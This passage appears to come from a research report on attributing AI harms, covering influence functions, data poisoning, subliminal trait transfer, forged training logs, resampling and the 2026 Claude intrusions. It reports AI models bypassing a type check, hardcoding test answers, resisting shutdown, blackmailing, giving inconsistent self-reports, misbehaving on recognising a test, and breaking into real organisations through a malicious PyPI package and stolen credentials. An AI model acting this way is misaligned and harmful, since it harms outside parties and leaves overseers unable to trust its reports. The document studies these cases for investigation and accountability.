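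Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested the method on data that had clearly changed a model. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 230 harmless examples and 20 harmful ones, which raised the share of harmful requests it complied with from 0.24% to 90.48%. Harmless examples alone raised it only to 0.48%. For each harmful answer, the researchers checked whether the example with the highest influence score was one of the 20 harmful ones. For three versions of the method, it was in 0.1%, 0.3% and 7.3% of cases, worse than the 8% expected from picking at random. A simple comparison of the model's internal representations picked out a harmful example in 97.7% of cases, although similarity alone doesn't show that an example had an effect.

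MAGIC greatly improved on these results. It computes the influence function exactly by working backwards through every training step, with the seed and data order fixed. When Ilyas and Engstrom deleted 1% of the data, MAGIC scored 0.96 on an image classifier, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. It scored 0.97 on a fine-tuned language model with 2 billion parameters, where existing methods did no better than guessing. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) replicated this advantage with their own software. Using 400 retrained copies of a fine-tuned GPT-2, they measured 0.98 for MAGIC and 0.26 for EK-FAC. SOURCE, which approximates MAGIC's backward calculation, scored 0.39.

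MAGIC costs three to five times as much as the original training. That may be acceptable for a single incident if the suspect data came from fine-tuning, but for the pre-training of a leading model it would be several times the developer's largest expense. The method also needs the intermediate states of the training run, which outsiders rarely have, and a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the data. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred steps of initial training often make a procedure smooth enough, but MAGIC can't then account for the data used in those steps.

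Researchers have not yet shown comparable accuracy on large pre-training runs. Quirke and colleagues applied MAGIC to a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters. To check the result, they deleted the 10% of training tokens with the highest scores, which raised the loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for random tokens. This confirms that the high scores were informative but does not test the low ones. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed to study many outputs at once, but its largest language model had 92 million parameters. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines methods that also follow the training run but need less computation. After being corrected for the optimiser that developers really use, these methods achieved correlations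 between 0.28 and 0.67 on a model with a billion parameters, depending on the size of the training steps.

### Scores near zero

A maker who wants to rule out the forum pages as the source needs the low scores to be accurate, but researchers have tested low scores less than high ones. Basu and colleagues tested both in a small image classifier. The estimates matched the results of retraining well for the 100 examples with the highest scores, but much worse for 100 examples around the 30th percentile.

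One cause is that the gradient for a text shrinks as the model learns it. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual gradient for a token is (1 − p) times the gradient of an alternative measure, the negative log-odds, where p is the probability the model gives the token. If the chatbot predicts the figures on the forum pages with a probability of 0.99, the usual gradient for those figures is 1% of the alternative. The pages can therefore score close to zero because the model learned them well.

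Attribution is harder still when many documents state the same fact. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each one. When a single document stated each fact, TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, fewer than 10% of the right documents appeared among its top 50. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. Averaging over whole documents also diluted the few tokens that mattered. When the researchers switched to log-odds and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document, one simple method went from finding 1% of the right documents to finding all of them. The same documents can therefore look irrelevant or decisive depending on how an analyst adds up the scores.

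Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on pre-training in *Under the Influence*. They trained one model on all of English Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that supported a set of facts, such as which city is a country's capital. They removed every sentence that mentioned both names in a fact and, for less common names, also the sentences that mentioned only one. They report that the first model got about 660 of 3,221 facts right, and that the second still got about 60% of those right.

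The removed data had clearly mattered for the facts that the second model had lost. Yet sentences containing both names made up at most 26% of the best attribution method's top ten results, or 35% in a model trained on a different collection of texts. Most of the other results mentioned only one of the names. Many of those sentences may well have helped the model, so the method was not simply wrong to rank them highly. But a maker who reads the ten documents ranked most influential for "330 mg" and finds none that confuses pounds with kilograms has not ruled out such documents as the source.

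The 60% of facts that survived would help a maker more. If the chatbot had learned the rule from many sources, deleting the forum pages would leave the rule in place. The maker would then clear the pages under the but-for test, but this overdetermination would also be evidence that the defect has other sources in the data.

Different methods can also give different answers about the same document. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose a method that supports the desired claim and ignore contrary results from other methods. A maker can do this without manipulating any score, so the maker should choose the method in advance, as with ablations.

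### Ten thousand near-duplicates

Suppose the faulty advice spread across the web, and the training data contains 10,000 reworded copies of the same forum page. If every copy adds 0.0004 logits to the lead of "330" over "150", each copy's effect is negligible, but together they add 4 logits. If 330 leads by 2 logits with the copies, it would trail by 2 without them. Deleting all the copies would then reduce the probability of 330 from 88% to 12%, assuming the chatbot again chooses only between these two figures.

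In this simple case, an investigator can add up 10,000 accurate scores and get the right total. But the first few hundred copies of a page probably affect a model more than the last few hundred. Suppose the lead with n copies is instead 4n/(n + 100) − 2.

| Copies in the training data | Lead of "330" in logits | Probability of 330 mg |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.96 | 88% |
| 9,999 | 1.96 | 88% |
| 1,000 | 1.64 | 84% |
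| 100 | 0 | 50% |
| 0 | −2 | 12% |

Deleting one copy now lowers the lead by about 0.000004 logits. Adding up that effect for all 10,000 copies predicts that deleting them all would lower the lead by 0.04 logits, but it actually lowers it by 3.96, about 100 times as much. Even if the maker deletes 9,000 copies and retrains, the chatbot still answers 330 mg 84% of the time. Although the copies together decided the answer, each scores only 1/9,900 on the responsibility measure described earlier for putting 330 in the lead, because 9,899 others would have to be deleted before that copy made a difference.

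Most attribution methods rely on this kind of addition. Quirke and colleagues state that they assume the effect of removing a set of examples is roughly the sum of the effects of removing each one. MAGIC also adds up individual influences, and its predictions become less accurate as the deleted share of the data grows from 1% to 20%. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) explain in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* that the approximation suits small changes, whereas removing a group is a large one. They still found that predicted and actual group effects were correlated. But correlation would not be enough for the maker, because a method can rank groups correctly and still underestimate each effect a hundredfold.

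The safer test is to delete the whole group and retrain. The maker must first find all the copies, including paraphrases that a search for identical text would miss. The maker can also add the group to data that contains no such advice, train a new model on it, and check whether that model makes the error. If it does, the pages were enough for the model to learn the rule, whatever their individual scores.

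### Defects that a search of the data can miss

Instead of estimating influence, a maker might search the training data for anything resembling the defect and report finding nothing. Two findings from 2025 limit what a maker can prove this way.

Cloud and colleagues found that a trait can pass from one language model to another through data that never mention it, which they called subliminal learning. In their experiment, summarised in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief and colleagues, 2026), the researchers told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on only those sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes named the cat. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that the effect also occurred with computer code and written reasoning, and that the researchers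 had filtered the teacher's outputs.

Training data can transmit a trait even if no single record contains it. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that preserved only how often each number came first in the teacher's answers. In small models, these artificial sequences still transmitted 40–92% of the effect. Because part of the signal was in the frequencies, reading the records one by one or searching for keywords would not have revealed anything suspicious. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can also acquire a different trait from the teacher's, so testing only for the teacher's trait can miss the effect.

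Researchers disagree about how general the phenomenon is. As the title of their paper suggests, Nief and colleagues attribute it to LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Cloud and colleagues' attempts to transmit traits between different kinds of model mostly failed, but *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* cites later work by Aden-Ali and colleagues that succeeded using ordinary language instead of numbers. The traits in these experiments were mostly simple preferences, and a rule about units of weight may not spread the same way. Still, if another model wrote part of the chatbot's training data, searching that text and finding nothing would not rule it out as the source. The maker would also need to test the model that wrote it.

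The second finding is that the number of malicious documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed nearly constant as models and datasets grew. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The largest dataset was about 43 times the size of the smallest, so the necessary share of poisoned documents fell by roughly the same factor. The number needed also stayed nearly constant in fine-tuning.

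A maker therefore cannot dismiss a few suspect documents because they form a tiny share of the data. It also cannot rely on inspecting a sample. If 200 documents out of a billion are malicious, a random sample of a million has an 82% chance of containing none of them. A complete search avoids this problem, but only if the investigators can recognise malicious documents.

### Whether the weights reveal what the model was trained on

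The maker may also deny that the forum pages were in the training data at all. The finished weights alone may not show whether this is true. In each step of training, software computes a gradient for every example in a small batch and moves the weights by an amount that depends on the average. In a model with a single weight, a batch with gradients of 1 and 3 moves the weight as far as a batch with gradients of 2 and 2. Someone could hide the first batch by recording the second in the training log, and the weights would fit the false log equally well.

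Thudi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, call this forging. They were writing about unlearning, in which a developer promises to remove a person's data from a model. If the same weights could have come from training with or without the data, nobody can verify the promise by examining them, so the developer has to prove which procedure it followed. They point out that forging is also a problem for data attribution generally.

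*zkUnlearner* (2025) distinguishes exact forging, in which the substitute batch produces an identical update, from approximate forging, in which it produces a similar one. Matching the update to one weight is easy, but an exact substitute must match the updates to all of a real model's millions or billions of weights. Baluta and colleagues replied to Thudi's group in 2023 that exact forging fails in practice. They gave conditions under which no other set of examples could have produced a given update, and the training runs they checked met those conditions. They also found that small errors from approximate forging grew during later training into visible differences between the final models.

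The reply makes a detailed training log much harder to fake if the investigator can compare it with exact intermediate weights. It doesn't let anyone determine the training data from the finished model. Even a perfect forgery would not prove that the pages were harmless, because the forger replaces them with examples chosen to have the same effect. The but-for question concerns a model trained without the pages or any such replacements.

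A signed training record would help establish what the model was trained on. During training, the maker would compute a digital fingerprint of each batch, of the code and seed, and of the weights at regular intervals. It would sign these fingerprints and deposit them with an outside party that records the date. After an incident, an investigator could search the recorded data for the forum pages and re-run selected stretches of training to check that they lead from one set of saved weights to the next. If the pages are absent, the maker can rule them out as a direct source, which it could not do with any influence score. If they are present, the record supplies the data order and intermediate weights needed to estimate their effect with MAGIC.

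Such a check has to tolerate small differences, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, so a forged record that is close enough might pass. Signing the record before any incident reduces this risk, because the maker would not yet know which pages it might later want to hide. The record should also identify any model that generated training data and include that model's own training record, because the faulty rule may have come from that model.

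## Re-running the model with the suspected cause removed

Running a model again takes much less compute than retraining it. Investigators can restore the model and the recorded transcript, change one thing, let the model continue many times, and compare how often the harmful output appears with and without the change. This method, called resampling, requires no access to activations or training data.

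The UK AI Security Institute used this method after an incident in July 2026. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, was taking part in a hacking exercise when it tried to slip malicious code into a software project on the open internet, maintained by a real person with no connection to the exercise. Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", so it might simply have lacked the information that they were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

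1. They returned to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code and condensed the transcript into a summary, as agent software routinely does in long tasks.
2. They added up to 16 statements to the summary, suggesting or saying outright that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise.
3. They let Mythos 5 continue 25 times for each number of additions, while a simulator invented the responses of its tools so that nothing reached the internet.
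4. They counted the runs in which it carried on with the attack.

Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions to the summary, so a lack of information about the maintainer doesn't explain the attack. When the summary also contained a section with an instruction not to attack, the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

A re-run can only detect causes that act after the point where it starts. Suppose the hospital's chatbot writes out its reasoning, and the maker restarts it just after the words "the child weighs 22 kg". The chatbot will answer 330 mg with or without the faulty rule, because the rule's effect is already in the text. To test for earlier causes, the maker has to restart from the nurse's prompt.

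### Changing the prompt or changing the model

If the maker changes "22 lb" to "10 kg" and the chatbot answers 150 mg, the unit in the prompt was a but-for cause of the wrong dose. The rule may also have been a cause, because it is still in the model and may do harm only when a weight is given in pounds. Editing the input can show which circumstances trigger a defect, but to test the chatbot without the defect, the maker has to retrain it or alter its weights or activations, then run both versions on the nurse's prompt. These changes can affect more than the defect. Ravfogel and colleagues compared original texts with the ones that altered models would have produced from the same random draws, and found that edits aimed at gender also changed unrelated passages.

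Swapping in a different model is easier but less informative. Given the same summaries, Anthropic's later model Opus 5.5 never continued the attack, so the situation didn't make an attack inevitable, and something about Mythos 5 contributed. But the two models differ in many ways, so the swap doesn't identify a particular defect. Similarly, the maker wouldn't clear its chatbot by showing that three rival chatbots also answer 330 mg, since all of them might have learned the rule from the same forum pages.

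Edits to the prompt can also miss redundant causes. In *Why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve an investor pitch and gave it a file showing that the company's main client used the product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. Kimi disclosed the problem or raised concerns in 65% of runs. Removing the ethically troubling content lowered this to 35%, and removing several suspected motives together lowered it to about 3%. Changing the country to Sweden lowered the rate from 18% to 13% once the researchers had removed other motives, but it had no effect by itself, so anyone who tested only the country would have ruled it out.

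### Replaying the same random draws

Resampling gives the rates at which outputs occur, and the Tian–Pearl bounds limit what an investigator can infer from those rates about one output. If the software recorded its random draws, the investigator can instead compute what the changed model would have written on that occasion.

One way to draw a token is the Gumbel-max method. The software takes the logarithm of each token's probability, adds a separate random number to each from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, and picks the token with the highest total. Over many draws, it picks each token at a rate that matches the token's probability. Once the random numbers are known, the probabilities determine which token it picks.

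Suppose the chatbot has a 0.6 probability of answering "330" with the faulty rule and a 0.3 probability without it, and otherwise answers "150". The table shows two occasions when it answered 330 mg.

| Recorded noise for "330" and "150" | Totals with the rule | Totals without the rule | Answer without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.5 | −0.31 and −0.42 | −1.00 and 0.14 | 150 mg |
| 1.5 and 0.1 | 0.99 and −0.82 | 0.30 and −0.26 | 330 mg |

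The wrong dose depended on the rule only on the first of the two occasions. Resampling with fresh draws could not have distinguished the two occasions, however many times it was repeated.

If nobody recorded the noise, an investigator can infer which values would have produced the text, as Ravfogel and colleagues do. Half of the draws that give "330" with the rule still give it without the rule (0.3/0.6), so the probability that the rule was necessary is 0.5, though this figure depends on the sampler.

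Suppose the software instead draws one number between 0 and 1, adds up the token probabilities from most to least likely, and picks the token at which the total reaches that number. With the rule, "330" comes first and covers every number up to 0.6. Without it, "150" comes first and covers every number up to 0.7. Every draw that produced 330 mg would therefore have produced 150 mg without the rule, so the probability of necessity is 1. Both samplers answer 330 mg in 60% of runs with the rule and 30% without it, so counting answers can't distinguish them. Their probabilities of necessity, 0.5 and 1, are the lower and upper Tian–Pearl bounds for these rates.

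Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, demonstrated the problem with four possible outcomes. Outcome 2 had occurred, and a change left its probability at 0.25 while lowering that of outcome 3 from 0.3 to 0.25. The counterfactual result was outcome 3 or outcome 4, depending only on the order in which the sampler listed the outcomes. Oberst and Sontag found it odd that a change could turn the result into an outcome it had made less likely, and they favoured the Gumbel-max method because it has a property that rules this out. They also proved that, with two outcomes, this property implies monotonicity, the assumption that helps a maker so much. They say that data can't test such assumptions.

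Inferring the noise this way also favours the maker more directly. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that the procedure always raises the probability of the token that originally appeared. In the example, the chance of 330 mg without the rule rises from 0.3 to 0.5. A maker should use the sampler that was running at the time, which it can look up in its own code, rather than choose one after the incident.

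*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz et al., 2024) shows that recording the random draws takes little memory, because the software can store the state of its random number generator at each token instead of the noise itself. The original seed alone may not be enough, because if the re-run starts partway through the text, the seed's first draw goes to the wrong token.

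Even a perfect record is less useful for long outputs. Chatzi and colleagues replayed the generation of a short story about a ship's captain with the same noise. Deleting the word "trusty" from the first sentence left the story unchanged until its last few words, while renaming the captain led to a different ending. Once two versions diverge, the recorded noise applies to different sentences, so a later match or mismatch is weak evidence about the original event. Replay therefore works better for a single figure, such as a dose, than for an agent's work over many hours.

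### Why identical runs differ

The same prompt often produces different answers even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely token. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) documented this early on. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) relays an explanation from the company Thinking Machines Lab that servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and that the make-up of the batch can affect how the chip does the arithmetic. The nurse's answer may therefore depend on who else was using the service at that moment.

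*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found differences between runs that reused stored computations and runs that didn't, even when requests were sent one at a time rather than in batches. It also cites a study in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the serving software changed. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found negligible variation for tokens with probabilities close to 0 or 1 but significant variation for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

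Small differences matter more when a model reasons at length before it answers. If rounding had a 0.1% chance of changing each token, at least one token in a 1,000-token chain of thought would change in 63% of runs, and everything after it could differ.

Developers can make inference deterministic, but doing so slows the service. *LLM-42* (2026) measured the slowdown from the standard method, which makes each result independent of the batch. When one request that needed a deterministic answer was added to ten that did not, the server's total output fell by 56%, because the whole batch had to use slower code. *CoRun* (2026) presents a method that produces 15% to 324% more output than the standard one. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the method proposed in *LLM-42* slows the service roughly in proportion to the share of requests that need determinism, so a hospital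 could limit the slowdown by using it only for dosing questions.

The hospital would need to use deterministic inference before anything went wrong. Switching to it afterwards makes the re-runs agree with one another, but not necessarily with the answer the nurse received. An investigator should first replay the unchanged chatbot with the recorded random draws. If it doesn't answer 330 mg again, the replay can't show what would have happened without the rule. Comparisons of rates are less fragile, provided the versions with and without the rule run on the same hardware and software under a similar load.

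### When the harmful output never appears

Suppose engineers remove the rule and see no wrong dose in n runs. If the true rate of wrong doses is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, which is the upper end of a 95% confidence range. Zero wrong doses in 300 runs is therefore consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%.

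Järviniemi and colleagues obtained this result in a second experiment, for which they built 100 simulated hacking exercises with an out-of-scope target nearby. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to such a target in 60% of runs. Opus 5.5 never did in 300 runs, three per exercise. The upper bound on its attack rate is 1% if all 300 runs are independent. But runs of the same exercise probably resemble one another, and if the three always agreed, there would be only 100 independent results and the bound would be 3%. Because no run produced an attack, we can't tell from the results how closely the three agree, so the 3% bound is safer.

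In the first experiment, a more extreme case, Opus 5.5 made no attack in 225 runs, but all of them continued the same transcript with different edits. The bound of 1.3% applies only to that transcript and mix of edits, and more runs wouldn't extend it to another situation. Similarly, 10,000 runs of the nurse's prompt can establish how the chatbot behaves on that prompt, but supporting the claim that the rule never affects doses would require testing many different prompts.

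Zero can also mean that the test failed to recreate the incident, as when the chatbot never answers 330 mg in 300 runs with the rule or in 300 without it. The chatbot did give that wrong dose originally, so either the test is missing something about the original run or the output is rare. In either case, the rule could still have been necessary for the wrong answer.

### Showing that two rates are close

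When the output does appear, the maker needs to show that removing the rule makes no important difference. As with ablations, finding no significant difference isn't enough. Suppose the chatbot answers 330 mg in 90 of 100 runs with the rule and 90 of 100 without it. The observed difference is zero, but its 90% confidence interval runs from about −7 to +7 percentage points.

The maker needs an equivalence test like the one Kousar and Zia used, which requires the whole interval to fall inside a margin fixed beforehand, such as 3 points. Using a 90% interval is equivalent to running two tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin. The result from 100 runs fails. With 1,000 runs of each version and the same rates, the interval shrinks to about ±2.2 points and the result passes. If both true rates are 90%, the maker needs about 1,700 runs of each version for an 80% chance of passing.

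Passing at these rates would help the maker considerably. If 330 mg appears in 90% of runs with the rule and at least 87% without it, the probability that the rule was necessary is at most about 14%. The same three-point margin would be far too wide for a rare output, since a rule that raised the rate of wrong doses from 2% to 4.9% would fall within it. The maker therefore has to set the margin in proportion to the original rate.

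### Benign explanations for alarming behaviour

Some researchers use resampling and edited prompts to find out why a model did something alarming, and call this model forensics. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post about this work, calls an action misaligned if the system knew the action violated the user's intent and proceeded anyway, and a mistake if the system caused harm without realising it. To avoid assuming that models have human-like minds, the post treats a motivation as a simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour across many situations.

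It reviews ten cases in which closer study suggested a more innocent explanation than the first one. The table gives five.

| What the model did | First suspicion | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled a shutdown mechanism while solving maths problems | Self-preservation | It stopped once the prompt made clear that the instruction to allow shutdown had priority |
| Blackmailed people when threatened with deletion (Claude Opus 4.1) | Self-preservation | Removing an instruction to consider its ability to go on pursuing its goals cut the rate from 86% to 18% |
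| Broke a rule to use only one tool after that tool had failed (Gemini 3 Pro) | Deception | It stopped once the prompt explained what to do if the tool failed |
| Wrote test answers directly into its solution (Kimi K2 Thinking) | Cheating to score well | It stopped when it had to state after each turn whether it risked doing this |
| Invented search results to replace planted defamatory ones (Claude Opus 4.5) | Deception | It treated the planted text as an attack of a kind it had learned in training to ignore |

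These cases are a good reason not to infer a motive from a single action. They don't show how often alarming behaviour is innocent, because they were chosen for the post to make that point. They also don't show that the models had no defect. In the blackmail case, the instruction accounted for most of the behaviour, but a model that blackmails people in 18% of runs without the instruction still has a serious problem. Claude's invented search results came from something it had learned in training, so they are evidence of a defect even if no deception was involved. These benign explanations rule out only a bad motive, so a maker who wants to deny a defect has to prove more.

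The benign explanation sometimes fails, as it did for Mythos 5. The model's reasoning also contained many poor arguments that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign of a planted target, although many human programmers keep such files. Every clearly invalid argument that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported continuing the attack, and they consider motivated reasoning likely.

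### The shortcuts of Kimi K2 Thinking

One instructive null result concerns Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Researchers asked it to add an automatic check for type errors (mismatches between kinds of data) to a software library and then save its changes. The library already contained many type errors, so the new check blocked the save. Kimi could either fix them all or break its instructions by bypassing the check. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs, sometimes remarking that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

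The researchers first tested whether Kimi took the shortcut by mistake. If Kimi was avoiding effort, it should take the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors, and it did. If it had misunderstood the task, then when asked about the situation as an outsider, it should sometimes say that the errors didn't need fixing, and it never did. They concluded that the shortcut was intentional.

They then tested whether Kimi knew that the user would disapprove. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, expecting a model that wanted to conceal a shortcut to limit the reviewer's view more often after taking one than after honest work. They never saw this pattern. The post concludes that the laziness was real and that there was no substantial evidence of misalignment, but adds that this is an absence of evidence and that "we could easily be wrong". *Model Incrimination*, the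 research paper behind the post, also reports confounds that limit confidence in the result.

The post gives three possible explanations. Kimi might have suspected a test, it might not have understood what the choice of reviewer scope meant, or it might have known that the user would disapprove but been unwilling to hide the shortcut. The third especially weakens the test, because people often break rules without covering their tracks. The post itself advises changing one's mind very little when a prediction fails, unless there is strong reason to think the test would have detected a real effect. By that standard, the review test is weak evidence. Researchers could strengthen it with a positive control, by training a model to take shortcuts and conceal them, then checking whether it chooses the narrow review.

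The first stage also has a weakness, because it relies partly on what Kimi said when asked. In the UK institute's experiments, once the summary contained about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it kept attacking. So a model's answer to a direct question may not reveal what guided its behaviour during a task.

Even if the null result is right, it shows only that Kimi did not knowingly defy the user. The study also found that a tendency to avoid effort, which is a property of the trained model, caused the shortcuts.

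### Models that suspect a test

Investigators usually re-run an agent in a simulation, because the websites and people it dealt with have changed or contacting them again would be dangerous. A model that detects the simulation may behave differently than it did during the incident. Aditya and Gerson distinguish simulation awareness, in which a model notices that its surroundings seem artificial, from evaluation awareness, in which it also infers what the test measures and adjusts its behaviour. They consider the second more misleading. In their investor experiment, Kimi K2.5 behaved almost identically whether or not it mentioned a test. This is reassuring, but a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

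A more serious problem is that Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether Anthropic's later models attacked far less than Mythos 5 because they were better aligned or because they were better at recognizing tests. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in a test of its alignment, while the later models did so much more often. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so the researchers left it out of their main analysis of the incident. Anthropic also resampled transcripts of intrusions by its Claude models, and acknowledges that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

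Recognising a test can also make a model more likely to misbehave. The post on model forensics cites Gemini models that recognised a test for a particular bad action and took that action on purpose. Editing the prompt may also make a scenario look more or less like a test, so a change in the rate doesn't always come from the factor the investigator meant to change. These problems matter most for agents that work for hours and can inspect their surroundings, because they have far more reason to suspect a test than a model answering a one-line question about a dose of paracetamol.

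## The 2026 Claude intrusions: an explanation given and withdrawn

In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had broken into the computers of three outside organisations, and it blamed the test environment more than the models. It withdrew that explanation forty-one days later and published the experiments that had changed its view, so outsiders can see how the claim failed when tested.

### The first explanation

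The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. In these exercises, a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Anthropic's prompt told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and it did not limit where they could look for the flag. The machines had access to the open internet because the two companies had misunderstood each other.

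Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three incidents.

- Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on its intended target, came across a real company with almost the same name, and broke into that company's systems instead. This happened in four runs.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them, a security company's scanner, leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into the company's database.
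- An internal research model lost contact with its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped after recognising that the company was real.

Anthropic called these incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The prompt had told the models they had no internet access. In their chains of thought, the models mostly treated what they found as part of the exercise, which Anthropic considered arguably reasonable. The newest of the three models had stopped on its own.

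This explanation was based largely on what the models had written about their own beliefs. Anthropic had begun its review only a week earlier, after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by OpenAI's models. Nobody had yet edited the transcripts to test whether the models would behave differently, so the claim didn't have even a null result to support it. The explanation also fitted one incident badly from the start, because Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was real and carried on.

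On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) partly withdrew the earlier explanation. It still described a failure of operational security, but added that the models had reasoned in a motivated way and had been willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. On 9 September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew the explanation fully and called these two problems biased reasoning and recklessness. The company wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed", explaining that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

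### What Mythos 5 wrote and what it could recognise

Most of the new evidence concerns Mythos 5, whose transcript has 1,881 actions. The model reached the internet at about action 30, settled on the PyPI plan by about action 70 and published the package at about action 1,400. At action 81 it wrote that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". One action later it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an attack and not acceptable, and then concluded that the internet was probably simulated.

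To test whether Mythos 5 could read the evidence correctly, Anthropic showed each tool output to a separate copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. In its original chain of thought, Mythos 5 had clearly reached that conclusion for only three actions, or 1%. It described the output as part of the simulation for 72% of actions and didn't address the question for the other 27%.

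The striking gap reflects more than bias. Anthropic asked the copies a direct question, whereas the original model was working on a task and commented only occasionally. The copies also hadn't read the prompt's false statement about internet access, which gave the original model a legitimate reason to doubt what it saw.

Another experiment avoids the second difficulty because the prompt stayed the same throughout. Anthropic interrupted the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to the upload, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers. That figure fell to about 15% by action 250, even though signs that the internet was real had accumulated, and was near zero when the model published the package. If Mythos 5 had simply trusted the prompt, its confidence in the simulation should have been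 highest at the start. The answers also changed abruptly when the software condensed the transcript into a summary, so the contents of the summaries may have influenced them.

The answers also depended on the audience. When Anthropic described its question as a private note that the operators would not read, the share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. When the model admitted some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. The model then took back the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. Anthropic concludes that at least one of two contradictory answers can't be an honest report of what the model believed. It found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading.

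### Changing the evidence in front of the model

With resampling, Anthropic could test the July explanation more directly. If Mythos 5 attacked because it thought nothing was real, signs of a real system should have made it attack less.

Anthropic returned to action 67, where the model was about to commit to the upload, and edited the preceding tool output to include signs that the target was real, such as genuine certificate details. It then let the model continue for five turns. In about 88% of runs, Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real, compared with about 11% without the edit. Yet it acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs either way. When Anthropic added signs of a simulation instead, the model almost never mentioned a real target but still acted outside the exercise at about the same rate.

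The jump from 11% to 88% confirms that the edit behind this null result affected what the model wrote. A stronger edit, which serves as a positive control, also changed what the model did. When Anthropic inserted one line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not an emulation, uploads by the original route fell to 0%, although in 22% of runs the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

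The null result does not rule out a modest effect. Anthropic reports that the difference was not significant, but it does not specify how small a difference would count as negligible. At action 58, where it ran the same comparison, the rates ranged from roughly 74% to 89%.

Two accounts of Mythos 5 fit these results. It may have sincerely thought the target was probably simulated and gone ahead because harm was not certain. Or it may have known this was wrong and kept saying it because it was convenient. The experiments don't show which account is correct, but both undermine the July explanation, because a model that attacks a target it considers possibly real is reckless. When Anthropic asked at action 81 for the probability that the target was real, Mythos 5 answered 5%. When Anthropic asked why it was proceeding anyway, it lowered the figure to 1–2% or less.

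Anthropic also suspected that the model carried on partly because it had already started. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder was the latest text in the transcript, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns followed it. In July Anthropic had written that a clear statement of scope in the prompt would probably have kept the models off the internet. The drop from 90% to 40% makes that less certain, although an instruction at the start of a task may have more effect than a reminder halfway through.

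### What the activations added

Anthropic also looked for signs that Mythos 5's activations did not match what it wrote. One tool was the template lens, which measures how strongly an activation resembles the average activation that precedes a given word in ordinary text. In passages where the model wrote in its chain of thought that the environment was simulated, activations resembled those before words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in matched passages. The text contained no such hedging.

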